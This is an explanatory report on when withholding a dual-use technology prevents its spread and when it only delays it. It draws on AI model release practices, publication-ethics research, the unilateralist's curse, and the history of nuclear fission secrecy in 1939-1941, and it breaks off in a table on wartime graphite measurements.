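# When withholding a dual-use technology stops its spread, and when it only buys time

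## What withholding means and whom it can delay

A dual-use capability is knowledge, a tool or a trained AI model that can be used for both good and harm. Withholding is any deliberate limit on who gets such a capability. People usually withhold a capability to stop proliferation, which is its spread to actors who did not have it. Nuclear physicists and cryptographers have practiced withholding for decades, and AI companies began in 2019. This report examines the claim that withholding can succeed inside a small community whose members share values, but only delays a state, company or criminal group that can reproduce the capability.

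Official definitions of dual use draw different contrasts. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, a summary of European Union export law, contrasts civil purposes with military ones and counts software and technology among dual-use items. The 2024 United States policy on hazardous biology, as the University of Illinois words it, contrasts benevolent purposes with harmful ones, whoever pursues them. A new policy replaced it on July 20, 2026. According to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, the new policy bars federal money for the most dangerous experiments, which can prevent a capability from being developed at all. The 2024 definition is wider and still suits the subject better, because the feared user is often a criminal rather than an army.

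### Forms of withholding

The simplest form of withholding is to keep results unpublished, as scientists did on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

A holder can also publish part of its work and withhold the rest. In March 2026 Google's quantum computing group announced that a future quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of such a machine), about a twentieth of the earlier estimate (Babbush and Neven, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, 2026). The group had previously published its circuits, the sequences of operations that carry out an attack. This time it withheld them and issued a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders check a statement about a secret without learning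 the secret. The technical paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), defends this choice on the ground that the weakness is hard to fix.

In a staged release, the developer publishes a technology in steps, with the most capable version last, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Under gated access, the model stays on the developer's servers and only approved users may work with it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* opened Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws, to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes a later version that is also open only to vetted organisations.

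Anyone who has an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model and alter it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, stresses that nobody can recall them afterwards. A developer who restricts access to a model can still revoke that access, tighten the filters, watch for abuse, or release the weights later.

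### Preventing spread and delaying it

Withholding prevents spread when an actor never obtains the capability or a substitute good enough for the same purpose. It delays spread when the actor obtains either one later than it otherwise would have. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) dates the end of a delay to the first moment at which an actor can use an adequate substitute for a stated task. A model may be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but no use for running an intrusion. Outside observers can't easily tell prevention from a delay that has not yet ended. A secret that has held for twenty years could still fail next month, so the historical record can refute a claim of prevention more easily than it can confirm one.

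Google's circuits show how short a delay can be. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published similarly efficient circuits about two months after the announcement. Gidney, who had found the original improvement, had not expected the secret to last the year. Schrottenloher was a fellow researcher in a very small field, not an attacker, and the case suggests that a field's small size is not enough to keep a secret. Anthropic never presented its restrictions on access to Mythos Preview as permanent. It wrote at the launch that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and it intended the partners to use the interval for repairs.

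Commey writes that withholding an AI model "delays only the actors that lack other routes to a comparable capability". These actors differ by field, but three kinds recur.

A small values-aligned community is a group small enough for its members to know one another. They have nearly all the relevant skill, agree on what should not spread, and do the withholding. A well-resourced actor is a state, company or criminal group with the money, skill and equipment to reproduce the capability without the community's help. An opportunistic actor would misuse the capability if it were easy to get but cannot build it. Withholding can therefore delay a state for a year and stop an opportunist for as long as nobody publishes an easy version. This means it can still work against opportunists even if some government will build the capability anyway.

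### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined how these differences bear on a decision to publish. They wrote after the argument over GPT-2, in which both sides had borrowed their terms from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this lesson carries over to AI, and they set out what one would need to know to tell. Their method is to estimate how much a disclosure adds to attackers' power to do harm and to defenders' power to prevent it, and then compare the two.

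On the attackers' side, Shevlane and Dafoe begin with counterfactual possession, the possibility that a would-be attacker would acquire the knowledge even without publication. The more likely this is, the less difference publication makes. An attacker may discover the knowledge independently, get it from other attackers, or find it in another research group's publication. Sharing among attackers multiplies the effect of any one discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to disregard the third route when deciding whether to publish. These routes fit ideas better than finished models. For models, Commey adds theft, leaks, access bought through intermediaries, and distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities.

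Whether potential attackers can discover a technology independently depends on who has the skill, which Shevlane and Dafoe describe as a spectrum. At one end, only communities that would not misuse the knowledge have the expertise and resources to produce it. At the other, the potential attackers have world-leading expertise and resources of their own. Withholding can stop the spread at the first end and only buys time at the second. This is close to a truism, because only people who cannot make the discovery themselves have to wait for someone to tell them. It is harder to say where a real field lies between the two ends and how quickly it moves.

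An attacker who has a publication must still be able to absorb and apply its contents. Shevlane and Dafoe break this capacity down into three factors. Receptiveness is whether attackers read the research and understand it. Sufficiency is whether the publication holds all they need or leaves them a large investment to make. Transferability is how easily defensive knowledge turns into offensive knowledge, or the reverse. For instance, a forger can test his forgeries against a published detector of machine-written text.

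For defenders, too, the first questions are whether they would have had the insight anyway and whether they can use it. A warning is worth little if everyone already knows of the danger, but a great deal if the weakness is one of many hidden ones. Shevlane and Dafoe then ask how many more people will work on a remedy once the result is public, whether an effective remedy exists, and how hard it is to spread.

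Ordinary software does well on these last points, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates carry it to users. Master-key locks did badly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive the key that opens every door in a building from the key to a single door, and the only complete remedy was to replace locks by hand across the world. Uranium enrichment is worse still, since the design of a centrifuge does not help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon. Google's quantum result is closer to the lock case, because cryptography that resists quantum attack exists, but moving whole payment networks to it takes years.

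Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch. That reasoning fits the fake text and voices of 2020 better than it fits a model like Mythos Preview, which finds flaws in software that defenders with the same model can also find and fix. The net effect on security then depends on whether defenders fix the flaws faster than attackers can use them.

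### The Goldilocks zone

Because the effect of publication depends on both counterfactual possession and the capacity to apply, it matters most to actors of middling capability, who can apply a result but could not discover it. Less capable actors cannot use the result, and more capable ones would have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone" and draw the impact of disclosure as a curve that rises and then falls as capability increases.

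Who gains from a published result depends on how hard it is to discover and to apply. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced it, even very capable actors gain from reading it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Einstein case". If the result takes almost no skill to apply, like a ready-made program that breaks into a computer at the press of a key, it can also help "script kiddies", novices who run attacks that other people wrote.

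An AI project usually produces several things, each with its own zone. Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that finds flaws in software. The laboratory can withhold the paper explaining the method, the code that implements it, or the weights. The weak actor is one person with a good home computer and no training in AI. The middling actor is a criminal group with several programmers and rented servers. The strong actor is a state agency with its own researchers and data centre. The table shows what each actor loses in each case, following Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning.

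| What the laboratory keeps back | Weak actor loses | Middling actor loses | Strong actor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper, with nothing else public | Nothing it could have used | A method it could follow only on a small scale | A great deal if its staff would not have had the idea, little if they would |
| The code, with the paper public | Little, since it cannot train a model | The work of writing and debugging its own version | Little, since its engineers can rebuild the code from the paper |
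| The weights, with paper and code public | A working tool, if the model is small enough to run at home | The most, since it can run and alter the model but cannot pay to train it | The price of a training run and the time it takes |

A laboratory that publishes the paper but guards the weights has therefore held back the criminal group while giving the state agency the one thing it might have lacked. That may be a sensible trade, but a laboratory worried mainly about hostile governments would want the reverse. The criminal group may not be held back for long, either. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a paper without code often prompts other people to write the code and make it easier to use.

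The size of a model matters as much as its openness. According to Commey, the larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025 runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes, which puts it within reach of a person at home. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the added risk of misuse lies mostly with well-resourced actors. For those models, the zone moves up toward such actors, and withholding the weights does less to delay weak actors than the table suggests.

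Calling attackers "weak" or "strong" also oversimplifies their capabilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes them by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and the time they are willing to commit. A rich criminal group with no biologist and a trained biologist with no money are both middling on average, but withholding a laboratory protocol would hinder the group more, while withholding an expensive trained model would hinder the biologist more. Anyone who draws the hump for a real case therefore has to specify which kind of capability the horizontal axis measures.

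### Security effects only

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only whether disclosure promotes or reduces misuse. It leaves out accidents, apart from a short appendix, and wider disturbances such as unemployment or military instability. It also leaves out nearly all the other benefits of openness, including economic growth, scientific progress, international cooperation among researchers, and the public's ability to see what laboratories are doing. Shevlane and Dafoe say their result should be only one input to a decision about publishing.

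For open-weight models, the omitted benefits listed by Tse and colleagues include outside audits of a developer's claims, safety research that needs direct access to the weights, adaptation to languages that commercial developers neglect, and use in places where sensitive data may not leave the premises. These benefits count even if they do not reduce misuse, so an open-weight model can come out badly on Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison and still be worth releasing. In Commey's model of delay, which weighs such benefits against the harm, release is better under some assumptions and control under others.

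## Why a small group can keep a capability back

A shared secret lasts until one member of the group reveals it. If each of n members independently does so with probability p in any one year, the chance that all of them stay silent that year is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of a leak is about 5% a year for 5 members, 39% for 50 and 99% for 500. Adding years raises the risk in the same way as adding members, so five people who keep a secret for ten years run the same risk as fifty who keep it for one.

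Shared values lower p, the chance that any one member breaks ranks in a given year. If they cut it from 1% to 0.1%, a group of 500 runs the risk that a group of 50 ran before. Shared values also make the members' errors correlated, so the formula, which holds only for independent errors, no longer applies. If all members always judged alike, the chance of a break would be p whatever the size of the group. Real groups fall somewhere in between. Suppose that p is 0.1% for each of fifty people in nine years out of ten, and that a crisis such as a war raises it to 9.1% in the tenth. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a break in a year picked at random is 14%, compared with 39% if p were 1% every year. In the crisis year it is 99%. A like-minded group therefore breaks less often than the formula predicts, but its record in quiet years is poor evidence of what it will do in a crisis.

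If there is also one outside programme with a 25% chance of success each year, it will succeed after four years on average, so the capability will stay exclusive for about that long even if every member keeps withholding it.

| Group, with p = 1% unless stated | Chance of a break in one year | Chance of a break in ten years | Average years exclusive, no outside programme | Average years exclusive, one outside programme |
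|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members | 5% | 39% | 20 | 3.5 |
| 50 members | 39% | 99% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 500 members | 99% | nearly 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Any number, p = 0 | 0% | 0% | no limit | 4.0 |

Once the outside programme exists, perfect discipline gives a group of five only another six months. A second programme like the first would cut the four years to a little over two. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p for a real community. Assuming a constant 25% also favours the group, because most programmes improve over time.

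### The unilateralist's curse

A member can release what the rest of the group withholds without being disloyal. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members want only the common good and can each act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous result. Such a group acts too often, because the member with the most favorable view of acting decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the lot's value wins it and tends to overpay.

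In the model, an action has a true value V*, which nobody knows. Each of N members sees V* plus a random error and acts if the total is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, a member wrongly favours a harmful action with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The chance that at least one member does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the same formula as for the broken secret, except that p is now the probability of an honest misjudgement. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the action's true value is −1, one member alone gets it wrong 16% of the time. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four members and 97% with twenty, even though no member is selfish or biased. Errors are much less likely to stop a good action, because one member in favour is enough to carry it out.

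N is the number of people able to act, including any the group doesn't know about. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. But staff at *The Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism and published it, arguing that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite.

To correct for the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each member becomes just reluctant enough to act alone to cancel the bias. Members can start by discussing the action, since pooling their evidence may end their disagreement. But people who have made a dangerous discovery may not know of one another, and discussing it may itself spread it. Someone who can't consult the others can still ask what the action would be worth if all of them had judged it less favourably. In Bostrom and colleagues' worked example,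 that person should act only if their estimate of the action's value is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. For the harmful action above, a threshold of 1 cuts the risk that at least one of four members acts from 50% to 9%.

Members can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to one person or a vote. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias, and in a group of five it lowers the risk from 58% to 16%. A majority vote lowers it to 3%, because at least three people have to make the same mistake. If a vote is impractical, each member can imagine one and act only if they think most of the others would agree. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend deferring to existing laws and customs that discourage acting alone. But national laws only move the problem to the level of nations, where the most permissive one decides for everyone. Bostrom and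 colleagues consider excluding from the vote any nation that intends to ignore the result, which may be fair but wouldn't stop that nation from acting.

### Objections to deference

A dissenter who defers to the group can end up staying silent when they are right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the documents secret. One answer is to give outsiders a vote too. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledged in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that this works badly for a dangerous capability. Outsiders cannot judge whether to release a method for making HIV airborne unless someone first tells them the method. The experts could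 imagine how informed outsiders would vote, but then the experts would still be deciding.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that people already conform too much, that institutions punish dissent with penalties from lost funding to prison, and that many people who defied the majority, such as Harriet Tubman, did great good. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. But they suggest that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that scientists are probably less deferential than they were before the Enlightenment. In the 2013 version they also admit that removing the curse could make matters worse if an old habit of conformity survives.

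The post's other claim, which bears more directly on withholding, is that in fields such as weapons technology people already understand the harms, and altruists who act alone are at most a minor factor. If so, the curse explains few of the cases in which a weapon spreads, and spies and rival programmes explain most of them. *The Progressive* is a single counterexample.

A commenter on the same post imagines a population in which 90% take their opinion from one guru. Their agreement carries about as much weight as the guru's opinion alone. A small values-aligned community has a milder form of this problem. The shared values that keep its members silent also make it less likely that one of them will notice when silence has become a mistake. Shared values can also make them too bold. According to Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), scientists who had altered influenza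 viruses answered their critics partly with reviews by researchers with priorities close to their own.

Armstrong, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts the model but thinks that existing institutions often make the curse harmless. A researcher who is too hopeful about a malaria drug and advances it despite a hint of side effects does little damage, because later stages of testing are meant to catch the error. The curse matters when there are no later checks, and Armstrong's examples are rare but extreme disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. The release of a dangerous capability can fit all three descriptions, and it can't be undone.

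### Why small groups enforce restraint more easily

People may agree that something should stay secret and still be unwilling to do what secrecy requires. Elinor Ostrom's *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* quotes the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that rational, self-interested individuals "will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless the group is quite small or some special device, such as coercion, makes them. Whoever provides a common benefit bears the whole expense but receives only part of the gain. If a benefit worth 1,000 to the group costs 100 to provide, one of five equal members gets 200 and has reason to provide it alone, while one of fifty gets only 20 and does not.

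This reasoning applies to secrecy only in part. Members do not divide safety from a weapon as they would money, so each is as safe in a group of fifty as in a group of five. But one member's silence makes a difference only if everyone else stays silent too, which becomes less likely as the group grows. With p at 1%, the probability that all the others keep quiet for a year is 96% in a group of five, 61% in a group of fifty and less than 1% in a group of 500. A price cartel has the same weakness, since one firm that undercuts the others can ruin it.

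Punishing cheaters is also easier in a small group. If one of two people in an exchange tries to cheat, the other can refuse to go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that contributors in a large group can't punish free riders by withdrawing without harming themselves. Scientists who answered a leak with more leaks would have the same problem. They need a penalty that hurts only the offender, such as an end to invitations and joint work, and this penalty hurts most in a field where everybody knows everybody.

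Ostrom, a political scientist, studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems run by their users. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2010), lists what the long-lived arrangements had in common. The users know who belongs. They watch the resource and one another, or appoint monitors who answer to them. Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders. Of more than 100 studies that tested her full list, two-thirds supported it.

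Ostrom and her colleagues also ran laboratory experiments in which eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool that paid less as it filled up. Standard theory predicted that the group would put 64 tokens into the pool, although 36 would have earned them considerably more. When they couldn't talk, they put in even more than 64. After talking face to face, they earned far more, although nothing bound them to their promises. When the experimenters instead let them pay to fine one another, they overused the fines and lost much of what they had gained. Groups that talked first and then chose their own system of fines did best, reaching 90% of the possible return.

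In a game about using a forest, people in five Colombian villages faced an imposed limit on how much they could take, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection. They took more than people in five other villages who had no rule but could talk to one another. *Popular information*, the Nobel Prize's summary of Ostrom's work, draws the general lesson that people break imposed rules more often and that insiders monitor better than outsiders. This suggests that a promise scientists make to one another would work better than a secrecy order for withholding a technology, at least among people who already agree on the danger. Ostrom warns against too much optimism, since many groups have tried to govern themselves and failed.

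Graduated penalties are also less useful for protecting a secret than for protecting a fishery. A mild first penalty makes sense for overfishing, because the offender does a little damage and can stop next season. But publishing a complete method does all the damage at once, so graduated penalties can only work on the smaller lapses that may come before, such as a careless remark at a conference. Monitoring easily identifies a member who publishes, since the paper carries their name, but one who quietly sells the method to a foreign government may escape notice for years.

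### Journals, funders and the race to be first

A field of thousands of researchers can behave somewhat like a small group if they all depend on a few gatekeepers. In 2003, after two published studies raised fears about biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for results especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice on them. The agreement had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may have helped to lift the unilateralist's curse. In 2005, two British research councils and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, issued a joint policy on the risk that work they fund could be misused. Scarce equipment can have a similar effect, because whoever controls the only suitable reactor or computing cluster can refuse an experiment before there is anything to publish.

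Whether gatekeepers can keep a result back depends largely on how they divide their authority. If an author can take a rejected paper to another journal, the most permissive editor decides whether it is published, so the unilateralist's curse applies to editors too. Giving every gatekeeper a veto leaves the decision to the most cautious one, and results that should be published are not. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. An author can also post a paper online without a journal, although the funder and the owner of the equipment will already have had a say.

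Gatekeepers have to contend with researchers' ambition. Scientific credit goes to whoever publishes first, so a researcher who holds a result back may lose the credit to a rival, while everyone shares the benefit of restraint. Armstrong calls it natural, and in today's competition even obligatory, for researchers to defend their own interests. Ambition raises p for reasons unrelated to misjudgement, so exchanging evidence will not undo the increase. Letting researchers claim a discovery without revealing it may help, and Google's zero-knowledge proof for its quantum circuits came close to this.

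### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers deciding whether to publish to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Researchers who want to publish often argue that restraint is pointless because another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe advise them to disregard such publications, and they apply the same advice to the related argument that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print.

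Suppose ten laboratories have found the same dangerous method, and each would keep it back if it could count on the others to do the same. If each expects another to publish, all ten publish, and their expectations prove correct. A common rule gets them out of this by letting them decide together whether all of them publish or none do.

The reply fails when outsiders do not follow the rule. If an eleventh laboratory is close to the method and has never accepted the rule, the ten can no longer prevent publication. They can only publish now or wait until the eleventh is ready to. This is roughly what happened with Google's circuits, since Google's decision did not bind the researcher at Inria. Shevlane and Dafoe allow for attackers who make the discovery themselves, but their advice is wrong when outsiders who mean no harm publish anyway. A laboratory that ignores these outsiders will overestimate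 how long it can keep the method back.

The ten may still be right to withhold their work, because the delay may be worth having. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against thinking only of the most capable wrongdoers, since many others have less talent and less computing power. Anyone who argues that someone else will publish is making a forecast, and should be able to say who that is and roughly when they will be ready. If the only candidates are colleagues with the same worries, it would be better to contact them before publishing.

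### Conditions for lasting restraint

A group is most likely to keep its members from releasing a capability if it is small and everyone can see who has released it. To keep outsiders from developing the capability themselves, the group must also have nearly all the relevant skill, and entering the field must require a lot of money or equipment, or years of training.

Improving a group's position on one of these counts can weaken it on another. A group can become smaller by excluding people, but those people keep their skills. Suppose a field has fifty capable researchers and five of them form a closed group. On the figures above, the yearly risk of a break inside the group is 5%, compared with 39% if all fifty belonged. But the other forty-five have promised nothing and may find the same result next year. A group is in a much better position when it is small because hardly anyone else in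 the world can do the work.

High entry costs help a small group withhold a capability because they limit the number of both members and rivals. A new rival is also easier to spot if it has to build a reactor or buy a great deal of computing power. But high costs do not stop a government that is willing to pay, and such a government can become the outside programme in the table. Even a perfectly disciplined group can then hold the capability back for only about four years.

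## Scientists who agreed to hold back

Nuclear physicists in 1939 nearly met the conditions for withholding a capability. Few laboratories could do the decisive experiments, the leading researchers knew one another, and one editor handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States. Their first attempt to keep results unpublished still collapsed within weeks, but a second, in 1940, lasted until after the war. Biologists have since tried several times, and their results depended a good deal on what the participants had to give up and for how long.

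### The appeal of 1939

News of fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, reached American physicists in January 1939. If each split released enough neutrons to split other nuclei, a chain reaction would follow, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee living in New York without a job, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on letters and interviews, traces Szilard's plan for secrecy to 1935, when he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists found the idea alien, and when he patented his work they suspected him of wanting money.

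In New York, Szilard took his worry to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, with a chance of about 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote when it is the chance of dying. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

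On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the strongest French group. Szilard said that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came, and the French concluded that the Americans had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. They believed that laboratories everywhere were seeking this result, but according to Weart, only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment.

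The Columbia physicists had sent their own papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, and he asked the journal to wait. When he heard of the French publication, he thought there was no secret left. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would decide whether a chain reaction was possible. He also expected the French to agree to secrecy eventually, because if Columbia stayed silent, it would see their results without revealing its own.

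On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a specific plan to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt secured their claim to the discovery, but the journals would delay printing. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

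Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and said in a second cable that he would publish. His collaborators later gave several reasons. He believed in open science. He did not expect every laboratory to keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, was the idea of two refugees at the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which seemed much nearer than a bomb. Even if everybody signed, he doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

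The French refused partly because American news reports had given them the impression that the Washington group had already announced the key result, when it had seen only a harmless side effect. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, instead attributes the refusal to a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. In both versions, the French thought the Americans were breaking their own rule.

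George Pegram, who had to decide whether Columbia would publish, made a similar mistake. By Szilard's account, Rabi learned that a physicist in Illinois knew of the Columbia results, and concluded that they were already common knowledge. The physicist had heard about them from Szilard and had promised to keep them secret. Pegram gave up on secrecy, and Columbia published.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was too high (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. Two pairs of German scientists separately alerted their authorities within days, and official research began in both countries.

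Weart judges that the effort came "within an inch of success". It fell one signature short, but that signature might not have made much difference. Germans had discovered fission and published the discovery, several laboratories could look for the neutrons once they thought of it, and popular articles were already describing explosive chain reactions. A pact in April 1939 would probably have delayed the German and British programmes by months, perhaps less, although those were the last months before the war.

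### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Within a year of fission's discovery, physicists around the world had published nearly a hundred papers on it.

Szilard first held back his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long calculation which concluded that a reactor of uranium and carbon would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it. He also hoped that the threat of publication would push the government into supporting the research, and Albert Einstein wrote to a presidential adviser that the paper would appear in print unless somebody held it up. In April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He saw that such requests did the most harm to scientists who had not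 yet established a reputation, and suggested that the government pay them for not publishing. At a meeting that month an admiral told the physicists that they could censor themselves if they thought it necessary, but the government would do nothing.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". Almost all natural uranium is uranium-238, which was thought useless for a bomb, and the rare uranium-235 is extremely hard to separate from it. Turner pointed out that uranium-238 in a reactor would absorb neutrons and change into a new element, which he predicted would undergo fission as easily as uranium-235. The new element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Because plutonium is a different element, it can be separated from uranium chemically, which is far easier than separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. Turner doubted that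 such a speculative paper could do harm, but at Szilard's request he asked the journal to delay it.

The delay protected Turner's idea for a few weeks at most. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner described. They had broken no promise and had not connected their work with bombs. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, report that German physicists read the letter and learned from it that a long-lived element 94 must form. One of them, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, had been considering element 93 as an explosive and realized his mistake from the letter. Anyone who knew the published theory of fission could then have guessed that element 94 would be fissile. American silence on plutonium therefore failed where it mattered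 most, though Germany made little use of the hint.

The letter drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, set up a firmer system. As a member of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, he proposed that journals send potentially sensitive papers to a committee before printing them. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940 and Weart to about the beginning of June. Breit chaired a subcommittee of six on uranium. He mailed each paper to the members and told the editor what they had decided. Journals published the harmless papers, while sensitive ones went only to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised authors that their work would eventually be printed with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

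Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any legal authority. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. By the time of his remark, the German army was pursuing what was left of the French army. Also, unlike Szilard, Breit wrote as an officer of a national body and needed only the editors to agree. He did not need the French, who had already stopped publishing. His promise about dates removed much of the reason to publish first.

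The arrangement delayed two papers on the discovery of plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted in January and March 1941 and the *Physical Review* published in April 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes the letters between the editor and two other physicists before he released 18 papers. The editor argued that the government's own report of August 1945 had already revealed their contents. He also told the president of the American Physical Society that he might face criticism. The president supported publication but urged more checks because of the "spy scare hysteria" of the time.

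How much the committee contributed to this success is unclear. Smyth calls it very successful and praises the scientists' complete cooperation, but he notes that war work soon absorbed most American physicists, so hardly any papers reached the committee. The army began guarding the important results in 1942, so the voluntary system had to work alone for less than two years, during which nearly everyone involved wanted the same side to win. Meanwhile, Soviet physicists took the lack of publications as a clue that the research was being kept secret.

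### Graphite and the German reactor

The Americans withheld a result in 1940, and their silence may have misled Germany. This is the main candidate for a case in which scientists' silence slowed a powerful state. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which is rare and expensive. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it to be very low. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but Pegram took Szilard's side and Fermi complied.

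In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg made the same kind of measurement on the best German graphite and got a much higher figure. Germany gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, of which it never had enough. Weart argues that publishing Fermi's value could have changed this and that "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed". Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, also blamed Bothe's measurement after the war. In Weart's account, secrecy also hurt the Allied effort, because French physicists who had escaped to England preferred heavy water too, and the British followed them.

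Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and reached a different conclusion. Both sides measured how far neutrons travel through graphite before it absorbs them, a distance L, and calculated the absorption from the formula

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of carbon atoms per unit volume and σₛ measures how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Both used a value for σₛ from the 1930s that was about a fifth too low, and so both overestimated the absorption. The table gives the figures before and after Park and colleagues corrected this error. Absorption is in millibarns, a unit of area that physicists use for the probability of a nuclear reaction. The last column expresses all impurities as the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons.

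| Graphite | Absorption, wartime figure | Absorption, corrected | Impurities as boron, parts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Germany, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Standard American grade, 1942 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
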